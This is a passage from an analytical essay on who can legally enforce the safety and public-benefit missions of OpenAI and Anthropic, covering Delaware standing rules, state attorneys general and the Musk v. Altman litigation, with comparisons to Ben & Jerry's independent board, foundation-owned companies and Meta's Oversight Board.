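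Stockholders can enforce the duty to balance, but section 367 sets a minimum holding. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion before its listing, the 2% stake needed to sue was worth $19.3 billion, so hardly anyone except the founders and the largest investors could have sued alone. The listing in November 2026 cut the minimum to $2 million, nearly ten thousand times less, and 200 people with $10,000 of stock each could now sue together. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), so its minimum was about $17 billion. That would also fall to $2 million if the company listed its shares. A stock market listing, which people usually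 expect to increase the pressure for profit, also lets far more people go to court over the mission.

The plaintiffs must own the shares on the day they sue. In a derivative suit, they must normally also have owned shares when the directors made the decision they are challenging. A campaign group therefore usually can't wait for a reckless release and then buy shares to sue over it.

An earlier version of the minimum, in the Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), mentioned only derivative suits, so a small stockholder could have argued that it did not cover a suit in their own name. Section 367 now covers every type of suit over the duty to balance. It doesn't affect other complaints at a public benefit corporation, and ordinary Delaware corporations have no minimum holding for derivative suits, as Open Casebook points out. Someone with a handful of Anthropic shares could therefore try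 to sue the directors for secretly enriching themselves, but not for neglecting the public benefit.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation may offer a way around section 367's minimum, because it requires directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. A stockholder who accused them of weighing lost sales in a safety decision would be trying to enforce the certificate, so section 367 might not apply. OpenAI's lawyers would probably reply that the rule is just a special form of the balancing duty.

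Stockholders also need a reason to sue. A successful suit over the mission would probably reduce the profits of a company they partly own. Large funds are more likely to complain that directors gave up too much money. *Not For Private Gain* (2025) told the attorneys general that no reported case had enforced a Delaware company's public benefit mission. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay by a venture capital firm, counts only four listed Delaware public benefit corporations that have faced stockholder suits of any kind. None of those suits concerned the balance between mission and profit.

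### Why judges defer to directors

Delaware judges generally don't replace a board's business decision with their own. They know less about the business than the directors do, and they see the decision after it has gone wrong, when the danger looks more obvious than it did at the time. Directors might also refuse sensible risks if they feared a lawsuit after every failure. Stockholders who dislike a lawful decision can vote for other directors, but this is a weak reason for judges to defer when the complaint concerns harm to the public, which has no vote.

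Section 365 applies similar deference to the duty to balance. It protects informed directors who have no conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved their decision. Suppose a board reads a long safety report on a new model, hears from two researchers who oppose the release, and approves it anyway. A judge would almost certainly let the decision stand, even if most safety experts would have waited. Plaintiffs would have a much better case if the board had never asked for the model's test results.

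The legal test therefore does more to promote careful procedure by directors than careful decisions. Variant dismisses this as an empty formality. But a board that must be able to show it read the evidence has a reason to ask managers for it, which matters because OpenAI's overseers have struggled to get information.

A director's stock in the company does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Dario Amodei could vote to release a model that would greatly increase his wealth and still receive this deference. Damages are also unlikely, because Delaware companies can excuse their directors from paying for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Variant concludes that stockholders can win only an order to change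 course.

Founders could use that exception to make the duty stricter, by stating in the certificate that neglecting the public benefit is a form of disloyalty. Directors might then have to pay damages. The company would probably find it harder to recruit good directors, because even a careful one could face a ruinous claim.

The public benefit form protects directors from investors more than it exposes them to suits over the mission. Craigslist was an ordinary corporation, and in 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defense its founders had used against eBay, a minority stockholder that wanted to make more money from the site. According to Variant, the court held that the directors could not protect the company's culture at stockholders' expense. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a good answer to that argument, because the law requires them to consider more than stockholders'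 money.

### Enforcing the right to choose directors

The Trust and the OpenAI Foundation can enforce their rights over board seats more easily than anyone can enforce a company's mission. Delaware's corporation statute lets any stockholder ask the state's Court of Chancery to decide whether a director's election or removal was valid. If Anthropic's managers refused to recognize a director chosen by the Trust, a judge could rule using only the certificate of incorporation and a record of the trustees' decision, without forming a view about AI safety.

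The two bodies differ in whether they can sue over the directors' judgment. The Foundation owns more than a fifth of OpenAI Group, so it easily meets the 2% minimum and could sue the company's directors for failing to balance competing interests. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would be suing themselves. The Trust has independent trustees but holds only one share, which isn't traded on the stock exchange, so it almost certainly falls short of both the 2% and the $2 million minimum. The trustees can replace directors who neglect the mission, but they probably can't sue them for it.

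### Attorneys general and OpenAI's charitable assets

A charity has no owners to sue directors who waste its money, so state attorneys general sue on the public's behalf. California's attorney general can act because OpenAI keeps its charitable assets there, and Delaware's because OpenAI formed the nonprofit there. They can ask a court to stop a transaction or recover assets. In 2002, the trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey tried to sell the company. No stockholder vote could have stopped the sale, but Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to block it, according to Variant.

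An attorney general's authority covers the nonprofit's directors but not the company's. Under the 2019 structure this hardly mattered, because the nonprofit managed the business, so an attorney general could hold the nonprofit's board responsible for what the business did. Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025 that this would change if the business became a public benefit corporation. If the new company's board put profit before the mission, the attorneys general would have no direct authority over that decision unless it involved a crime.

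In the 2025 restructuring agreements, OpenAI made promises about the company as well as the nonprofit. If OpenAI Group skipped a required notice or ignored an order to halt a release, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could presumably complain about the broken promise directly, without first proving that the Foundation's directors had neglected their duties.

OpenAI made the agreements with two state attorneys general, who accepted its commitments in return for not opposing the restructuring. Because the agreements are not court orders, breaking one would not in itself expose OpenAI to penalties for contempt. An attorney general would have to bring a case and prove the breach. Members of the public did not sign the agreements and probably couldn't enforce them.

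The attorneys general could also agree to weaker terms. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who wrote about OpenAI's structure with Idan Reiter, told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the October 2025 agreement because the structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. The attorneys general could refuse, but they are elected, and a later one may care less about OpenAI or more about keeping the company in the state.

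The law professor Roberto Tallarita doubts that the attorneys general have enough staff to supervise OpenAI. Jennings needed outside help just to review the restructuring. Continuing supervision is harder because officials must notice problems inside a company that changes its products every few weeks, while also watching thousands of other charities.

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust (property that someone holds for a charitable purpose) in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court also allowed suits by people with a special interest in the trust, such as its trustees, partly because it found relying on the attorney general alone impractical. Musk later used *Holt* and related cases to sue OpenAI.

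### Who can enforce Anthropic's Trust

Attorneys general have no comparable role at Anthropic, which was never a charity. Its Trust is a purpose trust without beneficiaries, so it needs an enforcer. Morley and colleagues report that the trust agreement gives this role to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders that have owned a large enough percentage of the company for long enough. The designers' 2023 account does not give the percentage or the period.

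They present this right as a way to hold independent trustees accountable. The holding requirements are probably meant to keep out speculators who might buy shares just before a dispute and sue to demand a payment. Investors who have stayed for years have more reason to care about the company's future. They also knew about the Trust for much of that time, so they can't easily claim that it surprised them.

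Suppose the trustees elected directors who wanted to spend most of Anthropic's money on a cause unrelated to AI. The company or a qualifying group of stockholders could ask a court to stop them, because the Trust's purpose is to help Anthropic combine profit with the responsible development of AI. The stockholders would not need the large majority required to override the Trust.

The people with the right to enforce the Trust are mostly those whose power it limits. That right would be much less useful if the trustees became too friendly with the founders, because neither Anthropic's managers nor its investors would have much reason to sue trustees who never caused them any trouble. But they might well sue trustees who delayed a profitable model, arguing that the Trust had neglected the profit half of its purpose.

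Anthropic could have added an enforcer with no financial interest, such as a university or an AI safety group. That would have given someone a reason to challenge passive trustees. It would also have created another unelected supervisor, and the founders would have had to decide who could remove it.

### Musk v. Altman: the claims and the right to sue

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. In August 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in federal court in California. He claimed that he had given the money to a nonprofit that would share its technology openly, and that the defendants had used it to build a closed, profit-seeking business.

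By November 2024 the complaint contained 26 claims. Musk had added Microsoft as a defendant, while his AI company, xAI, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member, had joined him as plaintiffs. They asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have stopped OpenAI's restructuring until the trial.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California denied Musk's request for a preliminary injunction against OpenAI on 4 March 2025 (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). No contract or gift agreement set out the terms of Musk's donations, so he relied mainly on emails, including one in which Altman assured him that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The judge called the question of whether Musk was likely to prove a charitable trust "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. She also noted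 that Musk had since offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, which undermined his argument that a transfer would cause irreparable harm.

But she agreed that the public would suffer serious harm if a nonprofit used tax-subsidized donations to turn itself into a business, and she offered an early trial. Joe Grundfest, an emeritus law professor at Stanford, considered the ruling a win for Musk even though he lost the motion, according to Local News Matters.

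The same order shows how much standing can depend on how a claim is labeled. Musk and Zilis also accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, which means using a nonprofit for transactions that benefit its own directors. Under California law, the attorney general can sue over self-dealing, and so can anyone the attorney general authorizes. The nonprofit's current members, directors and officers can also sue if they bring the attorney general into the case. Musk and Zilis had left OpenAI, and Attorney General Bonta had not answered their request for authorization, so they lost this claim without a ruling on whether any self-dealing had occurred. A serving director, such as Zico Kolter or Paul Christiano, would not have needed authorization.

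Before the trial, OpenAI again challenged Musk's right to sue as a donor, but the judge upheld it and explained why in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, dated 15 January 2026. A 1959 summary of American trust law had excluded the person who creates a charitable trust from those who could enforce it, but the 2012 edition, which California's courts use, includes that person. In 2005, California's courts had also let a donor sue after the University of California, Los Angeles, accepted money for a professorship in heart surgery and did not appoint a qualified surgeon.

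OpenAI also argued that much of the money no longer belonged to Musk when it arrived, because he had given it through donor-advised funds, whose managers own the money and take the donor's advice on where to send it. The judge answered that Musk had kept the right to advise the funds and had used it to direct the money to OpenAI. She reasoned that if such donors could never sue, only the attorney general could enforce a large number of charitable gifts.

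An ordinary donation gives the donor little power in court. Money given for a charity's general purposes creates no trust, so Musk had to prove that he gave his for something more specific. He claimed he had set two conditions, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it share its technology openly. The judge found enough evidence for a trial, including private notes from November 2017 in which Brockman wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him".

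The judge also let Musk pursue a claim that Microsoft helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. In a 2018 email, Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. The judge dismissed two other claims against Microsoft.

### The trial and the finding that Musk sued too late

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. The two main claims before the jury were that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Its verdict was only advisory, so the judge could have rejected it.

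Musk wanted $150 billion for charity and a reversal of OpenAI's restructuring (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts (SiliconANGLE, 2026). If Musk had won, a judge would have had to consider removing Altman, the chief executive whom OpenAI's directors had failed to remove in 2023.

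OpenAI's main defense was the statute of limitations, the deadline for bringing a claim. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Each period started when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong.

| Claim | Deadline | Musk loses if he knew, or should have known, before |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Three years | August 2021 |
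| Unjust enrichment | Two years | August 2022 |
| Microsoft's alleged help | Three years | November 2021 |

The dates come from International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Microsoft's date is later than the first because Musk did not sue Microsoft until November 2024.

Musk said he did not understand the full extent of the change until Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, around the start of 2023. He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had told him little about important details, such as the transfer of almost all its intellectual property to the for-profit. OpenAI replied that Altman had sent Musk the planned terms of the for-profit in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk had also testified that he began to suspect a swindle in 2017.

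On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge was already hearing evidence on possible remedies when a clerk interrupted to announce the verdict. An expert witness for Musk had by then spent about an hour tracing $134 billion of OpenAI's value to the donations.

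Gonzalez Rogers accepted the jury's findings as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said substantial evidence supported the verdict. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that she would also issue a short written ruling.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In July, International Business Times still described this appeal as a promise, though it reported that xAI had filed an appeal in a separate trade secrets case. Goldman noted that the judge had suggested Musk would have difficulty on appeal, because when he should have discovered the alleged wrong is a question of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn factual findings supported by good evidence.

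William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, insisted that the decision was substantive. He was right that the jury rejected an important part of Musk's story, namely that he could not have known earlier. But the court did not decide:

- whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust;
- whether Altman and Brockman broke any promise or duty to him;
- whether OpenAI's move into a for-profit business was lawful;
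- whether Microsoft knowingly helped with a breach;
- whether Musk's own conduct, including his attempts to hire OpenAI's staff, should have barred him from a remedy.

The case was also not about whether OpenAI's technology is safe, and the judge repeatedly stopped both sides from presenting evidence on that subject. The jury did not consider Musk's antitrust and unfair competition claims because she had set them aside for a later phase.

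The rulings on standing may matter more to other donors than the verdict does. They give a large donor who attached specific terms to a gift a good argument that they can sue a nonprofit that changes its purpose. But one trial judge made the rulings, applying California law, and other courts don't have to follow her. The rulings would not help anyone sue Anthropic, whose early backers bought shares instead of making gifts.

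The deadline also makes gradual change harder to challenge. OpenAI started a for-profit in 2019, took larger and larger investments from Microsoft, and replaced its structure in 2025. A donor who sued over the first step might have had little harm to show, while one who waited until the harm was obvious risked suing too late. Founders could reduce this problem by requiring the company to notify donors or an outside supervisor of each major change, to make clear when the time to sue began.

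### Vague missions and measurable triggers

Even a plaintiff with standing who sues on time has to show that the company broke a rule. Anthropic's broad mission of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit makes that difficult. If the company released a dangerous model, its lawyers could argue that the release served the mission. A judge has no good way to determine whether withholding the model would have been better for humanity over several decades.

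Many companies choose missions that are just as hard to violate. Variant gives the example of Vital Farms, an egg producer whose six public benefits include "bringing joy to our customers" and running a profitable business. Fried and Reiter describe a related problem. A company can reward managers for higher profits, but it can't reward the people who guard its mission for benefiting society, because that goal is so open-ended.

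Variant proposes missions and vetoes that depend on facts a court can check. A company could promise in its certificate of incorporation to release its most advanced models only after a named safety evaluation, or to keep a defined capability out of its products. An outside body could have the right to block a release when a model crosses a stated risk threshold. To decide whether the company released a model before its evaluation was complete, a judge would only need to compare two dates.

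A safety test written into the certificate would lose much of its value as the technology changed. A test that separates safe models from dangerous ones this year may be too easy next year or miss a new danger. It may also delay a harmless model, or one that hospitals and banks urgently need to find flaws in their software. Because a certificate is hard to amend, a company could be stuck with a bad test for months. But if the board could change the test by itself, it could weaken it just before an important launch.

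As a compromise, which Delaware law allows, a company could put the duty in its certificate and let an outside body choose the test. The test could then change every few months without a stockholder vote. But the outside body would gain a lot of power over the company, and investors would want to know who appointed it.

A precisely worded rule can also fail to cover actions it doesn't mention. The advertising technology company The Trade Desk required a two-thirds vote for certain changes to its certificate. In 2024, according to Variant, a Delaware court let it move its legal home to Nevada with a simple majority, because the clause did not mention such a move. An AI company with a rule about "new models" might similarly avoid it by describing a much more capable system as an update. Lawyers can reduce this risk with careful definitions, but they can't foresee every product.

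Investors may also object. Variant, which invests in young companies, admits that every control investors can't remove makes it harder to raise money. It expects investors to accept a veto over a short list of actions more readily than an open-ended one, because they can estimate what the short list might cost. It suggests starting with a clause that makes the mission hard to amend, then adding stronger controls when the company reaches agreed milestones. Few companies have such a clause. A 2024 study by the law professor Jens Dammann, which Variant cites, found that only four of 19 listed public benefit corporations required more than an ordinary majority to weaken their mission.

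Even with measurable triggers, someone has to notice a breach and have standing to sue. In 2025 *Not For Private Gain* proposed that OpenAI either give the nonprofit stronger powers over the company or write another enforcement system into the company's certificate. That system would have to be at least as independent and strong as the existing supervision by the attorneys general.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee offers a different way to give a court a clear question. It can order a halt without waiting for a model to cross a fixed threshold, so it can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw. If the company released the model anyway, a judge would only have to decide whether the company had disobeyed, not whether the model was dangerous. But the committee's power comes from a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group, and nine people sit on both boards. If those nine sided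 with the company, the committee would probably need an attorney general to take its case to court.

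## What happened when other companies gave a mission to independent guardians

In 2000 the Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's sold itself to the consumer goods company Unilever on the condition that a group of independent directors would protect its social mission and choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter call such people *mission guardians*, meaning self-appointed people who can override investors for the sake of a company's mission. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only other companies they found where guardians protect a mission that could conflict sharply with investors' interests.

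The arrangement lasted 25 years. Then a new parent company changed the bylaws, and all the independent directors left. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that they had no right to sue on the company's behalf.

### How Unilever and the independent directors divided power

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in 1978 and kept control through unequal voting rights after it sold shares to the public in 1984. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought all the stock but agreed to share power with an independent board.

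| Area | Who decided |
|---|---|
| Finances and daily operations | Unilever, through the chief executive |
| Appointing the chief executive | Unilever, after consulting one or two directors |
| The social mission and the integrity of the brand | Mainly the board |
| New products, product standards, marketing and use of the trademark | The chief executive, but the board could block a decision that harmed the brand's integrity |
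| Charitable giving | The board |
| Choosing the independent directors | The independent directors |

Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats, including one for the chief executive, and the independent directors filled the other nine. Unilever could remove an independent director only if a majority of the independent directors asked it to. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said the deal's permanence set it apart: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The directors' lawyers quote him in Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief that gives their side of the dispute.

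Ben & Jerry's directors could block a product or an advertisement, but the company's staff reported to a chief executive Unilever had chosen. By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Trust choose directors who can dismiss the chief executive.

For about two decades, the board and Unilever settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that the closure would violate the social mission, and by the board's account Unilever then kept the factory open. The directors also resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones. They considered suing Unilever several times but did not sue until 2022.

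### The 2021 decision on sales in Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s. His territory included land beyond Israel's 1967 borders, and around 2014 activists began pressing Ben & Jerry's board to end sales there. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told managers to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law made a partial withdrawal difficult, because a company could not refuse to sell in some of these places while selling elsewhere in the country.

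In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The directors had won that decision, but they did not control the company's website, and the chief executive had the company add that it would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The directors told NBC that this statement did not reflect their position.

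More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Zinger, whose license the directors had tried to end, sued both companies. In June 2022 Unilever settled by making him an owner instead of a licensee. It transferred to him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he wished, including the rights to its Hebrew name.

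The directors sued in July 2022, arguing that Unilever had no right to make this transfer without them. The two sides settled in December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. Sales continued across Israel and the West Bank, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*.

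### How a term limit removed the chair

The settlement led to new disputes. Unilever refused to fund the first two groups Mittal chose, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza and withholding promised payments. The board later also accused Unilever of suppressing criticism of President Trump and removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive for cooperating with the board. Unilever denied wrongdoing. In June 2025 it stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity that had received about $5 million a year from the company, saying the trustees were resisting an audit.

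In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company (Magnum). New bylaws limited Ben & Jerry's independent directors to nine years, including years already served. Mittal, who had joined the board in 2008, and two colleagues immediately became ineligible. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Six of the eight directors had left by late January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026), and the remaining two had ties to the parent company.

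The directors say this broke the promise not to remove them unless a majority requested it. Unilever calls it a lawful application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Whoever is right about the contract, a limit on removing directors offers little protection if the owner can change the conditions for serving.

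The founders could use their votes on the bylaws to force out the Trust's directors in the same way, unless Anthropic's certificate of incorporation prevents it.

### The lawsuit after August 2026

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation has since joined the 2024 lawsuit, saying that Magnum had stopped funding it. Magnum told Marrow that it remained committed to funding the foundation (*Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). In March 2026 Mittal separately sued Unilever for defamation (Bloomberg Law, *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation*, 2026).

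On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the main case and part of an eighth. The two claims that survived in full concern missed payments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). A dispute over the board's governance also continues. Castel made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever. Magnum told Just Food that the judge had decided only whether the remaining claims had a legal basis, not whether they were right.

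Judge Castel found that neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation had the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). The merger agreement called the directors custodians of the brand, but that did not give them this right. Founders who want guardians to defend a mission should therefore give them an explicit right to sue and money to pay for it, as well as a veto.

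Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new directors and said it intended to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen said the company had added the directors improperly, while a spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). In October, Cohen and Greenfield were exploring a plan to separate the company from Magnum and give its employees shares, but Magnum said the brand was not for sale (Mint, *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*).

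The company still takes political positions. In August its staff held up letters spelling "Fudge Fascism" in Washington to promote a new flavor, according to Food Processing's *While Ben Cohen Continues To Fight, Ben & Jerry’s Shows its New Social Activism* (2026). But Cohen argues that it has avoided criticizing the Trump administration when criticism was most needed. The original directors were supposed to be able to insist on positions that the owner disliked, and it is not yet clear whether their replacements would.

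### Can guardians do too much?

Critics of mission guardians usually expect them to do too little. Founders, investors and employees with shares all want growth, and a guardian who gives in to them avoids a fight. Fried and Reiter accept this criticism but add that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't replace guardians for causing needless damage, and nobody can measure their benefit to society well enough to reward them for it.

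Fried and Reiter call it "double trouble" when guardians hurt investors and also achieve the opposite of what they wanted. They find it at Ben & Jerry's, where Unilever lost money and the Israeli sales became permanent. They also find it at OpenAI, where the attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023 put investors' money at risk. Altman stayed in charge, and researchers who cared about safety later left.

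Fried and Reiter don't expect OpenAI's present directors to do the same, partly because the company presumably chose them to behave differently. They worry more about later directors. Ben & Jerry's independent directors in 2000 had served quietly on its old board, and nobody expected their successors to fight Unilever over Israel. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that an arrangement like this "has to work for the long term". He and Reiter therefore favor a stockholder override like Anthropic's.

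### How strong the evidence is

Three companies are too few to show how often guardians fail. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such arrangements might work for a long time, as the one at Ben & Jerry's did for two decades. Anthropic, the third company, has had no public crisis, but its Trust has also had no known dispute with the founders.

It is hard to measure how much the boycott cost Unilever's investors. Gioino reports that the company's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion in the months after the 2021 announcement. The boycott clearly hurt Unilever, but it probably caused only part of this loss, because the company also published disappointing financial results around that time and rising commodity prices were reducing its expected profit margins. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, after a failed attempt to buy a business from the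 drug company GSK. By then, the activist investor Nelson Peltz, who had urged Jope to end the boycott, had joined the board.

OpenAI is a weaker example, because the law firm WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused Altman's dismissal. Fried and Reiter concede that the directors may simply have disliked him. If the directors mainly wanted a chief executive they could supervise, they failed, but their failure is less useful as evidence of whether guardians make AI more dangerous. No one has measured whether OpenAI became less safe after the researchers left. Investors came close to losing everything, but the company recovered, and the employees' planned share sale went ahead within months.

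Ben & Jerry's directors may also have had too little power. Unilever appointed the chief executive and transferred the Israeli business over the board's objections. A board that could choose the chief executive or block the transfer might have ended the sales. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power, or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding. With more power, the directors could have achieved more, but their mistakes would also have harmed Unilever more.

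The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes it discusses, but not which side hired him. Much of the argument rests on contracts and court papers that others can check, so his role is no reason to dismiss it, but some of the paper's judgments favor Unilever.

One such judgment is that the boycott fell outside the company's mission. The company's founding document calls the mission "progressive" but also "nonpartisan", and the agreed priorities concerned matters such as sustainability and charity. But the directors point out in their brief that Ben & Jerry's had campaigned on Cold War military spending and the Gulf War before the sale, so taking a position on a foreign conflict was less of a break with its past than Fried and Reiter suggest.

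### The defense of mission guardians

van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, reached a more favorable view of the independent board. She found it "surprisingly resilient" and far more effective than contractual promises about how the company would behave. This makes sense, because directors who hold seats and choose their successors can keep raising objections, whereas a promise does nothing until somebody enforces it.

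Her note appeared in spring 2025, and within a year the independent directors had lost their seats. Her argument that the founders' decisive mistake was to sell the company has held up better. Without ownership or control, she argues, they had little power to protect its mission.

A fair assessment of guardians also considers what would have happened without them. If the board's account of the Waterbury dispute is right, Unilever would probably have closed the factory in 2008 without the board. Quiet successes like this get far less attention than public fights, so a study of famous failures will tend to underestimate what guardians achieve.

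The possible harm is also much greater at an AI company. A guardian's decision at an ice cream maker, good or bad, costs investors money, but a good decision at an AI company might prevent deaths, which could justify a greater risk of damaging disputes. Fried and Reiter recognize this possible benefit and say they don't know whether society is better off with OpenAI's guardians. But they expect guardians at only one or two companies to achieve little, because competitors will take up the profitable projects those companies abandon.

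### Why foundation-owned companies have milder conflicts

Many successful companies, especially in Denmark, belong to foundations or trusts. Fried and Reiter argue that these companies' record should not reassure OpenAI's investors, because their controllers either need the business to make money or have no outside investors to disappoint.

| Company | Who controls it | Outside investors? | Where the controller's interests lie |
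|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | A trust with about 80% of the votes | Yes | Income for a school |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that appoints most of the directors | Yes | A stable drug company, and income for research and charity |
| Bosch | An industrial trust with 93% of the votes | No | Running the business, while most profits paid out go to a charitable foundation |
| Patagonia | A purpose trust with all the voting shares | No | The founding family's mission, while a nonprofit holds the other shares |

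At Hershey, the trustees would breach their duty to the school if they chose directors who gave up profit for another cause. The company is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, so its directors must put stockholders first. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has a little more freedom, since one of its purposes is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research. But its other purposes are mainly to support medical research, hospitals and charity, which requires a steady income from the company.

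A foundation of this kind can still use its power forcefully. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chair and six other directors would leave after disagreeing with the foundation about how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chair became chair of the company's board the following month. The dispute was about how to revive a struggling business, so the foundation and other investors wanted broadly the same result. The case shows that a foundation can replace a board quickly, but not that one would do so to stop a profitable product.

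OpenAI falls between these companies and Ben & Jerry's. The OpenAI Foundation must put its mission first, but its directors also decide how to spend its share of the profits, which Fried and Reiter think may make them less willing to sacrifice profit. That would make a crisis like the one in 2023 less likely, but it would also weaken the Foundation's check on a model that is both dangerous and lucrative.

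### How long foundation-owned companies last, and how they perform

Steen Thomsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018) that Danish companies owned by foundations tend to survive longer, replace their managers less often and borrow less than other companies. Foundation ownership may explain part of this stability, because no buyer can acquire such a company without the foundation's consent. But founders usually give a foundation a business that is already successful, and a successful business would probably last longer under any owner.

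Earlier research had found these companies to be about as profitable as others. Henry Hansmann and Thomsen tried to explain why in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), which studied 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies performed better when the foundation kept more distance from their management, for example by having different board members. The study can't prove that this distance caused the better results, but it is a reason to doubt OpenAI's claim that having nearly the same people on both boards helps the mission and commercial success advance together. Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, so its arrangement is closer to that of the Danish companies that performed better.

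Trust control can also cost investors money. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), examined the Hershey trust's attempt to sell the company in 2002. After adjusting for the wider market, they found that the share price rose by more than 25% on news of the planned sale and fell by nearly 12% when the trustees abandoned it. Investors evidently expected the company to be worth more under another owner. This is only one case, and a share price doesn't measure the harm to a town that might lose its main employer.

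These studies measure survival and profit, so they offer little help in judging whether a foundation would give up profit to protect the public, which is the main reason for having guardians at an AI company.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg can replace every director of Meta, but the company has given an outside body, the Oversight Board, binding power over a narrow set of decisions. The board, which began taking cases in 2020, reviews whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts. Meta has promised to carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general policies, but the company can reject them.

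Meta pays for the board through a trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. Because the trust is separate from the company, Meta can't simply take back money it has already paid in. This gives the board more protection in a dispute than the Ben & Jerry's Foundation had when Unilever stopped its payments. But the trust will eventually need more money, and Meta can decide not to provide it.

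The best-known ruling by Meta's Oversight Board concerned Donald Trump, whom Facebook had suspended indefinitely in January 2021. In May the board upheld the suspension but objected that Facebook's rules did not provide for an indefinite one, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set a term of two years. The board can order Meta to restore a single post, but it can't dismiss Zuckerberg or stop the release of an AI model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release, though it too has power over specific decisions and not over executives.

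## How these arrangements compare with public constitutions

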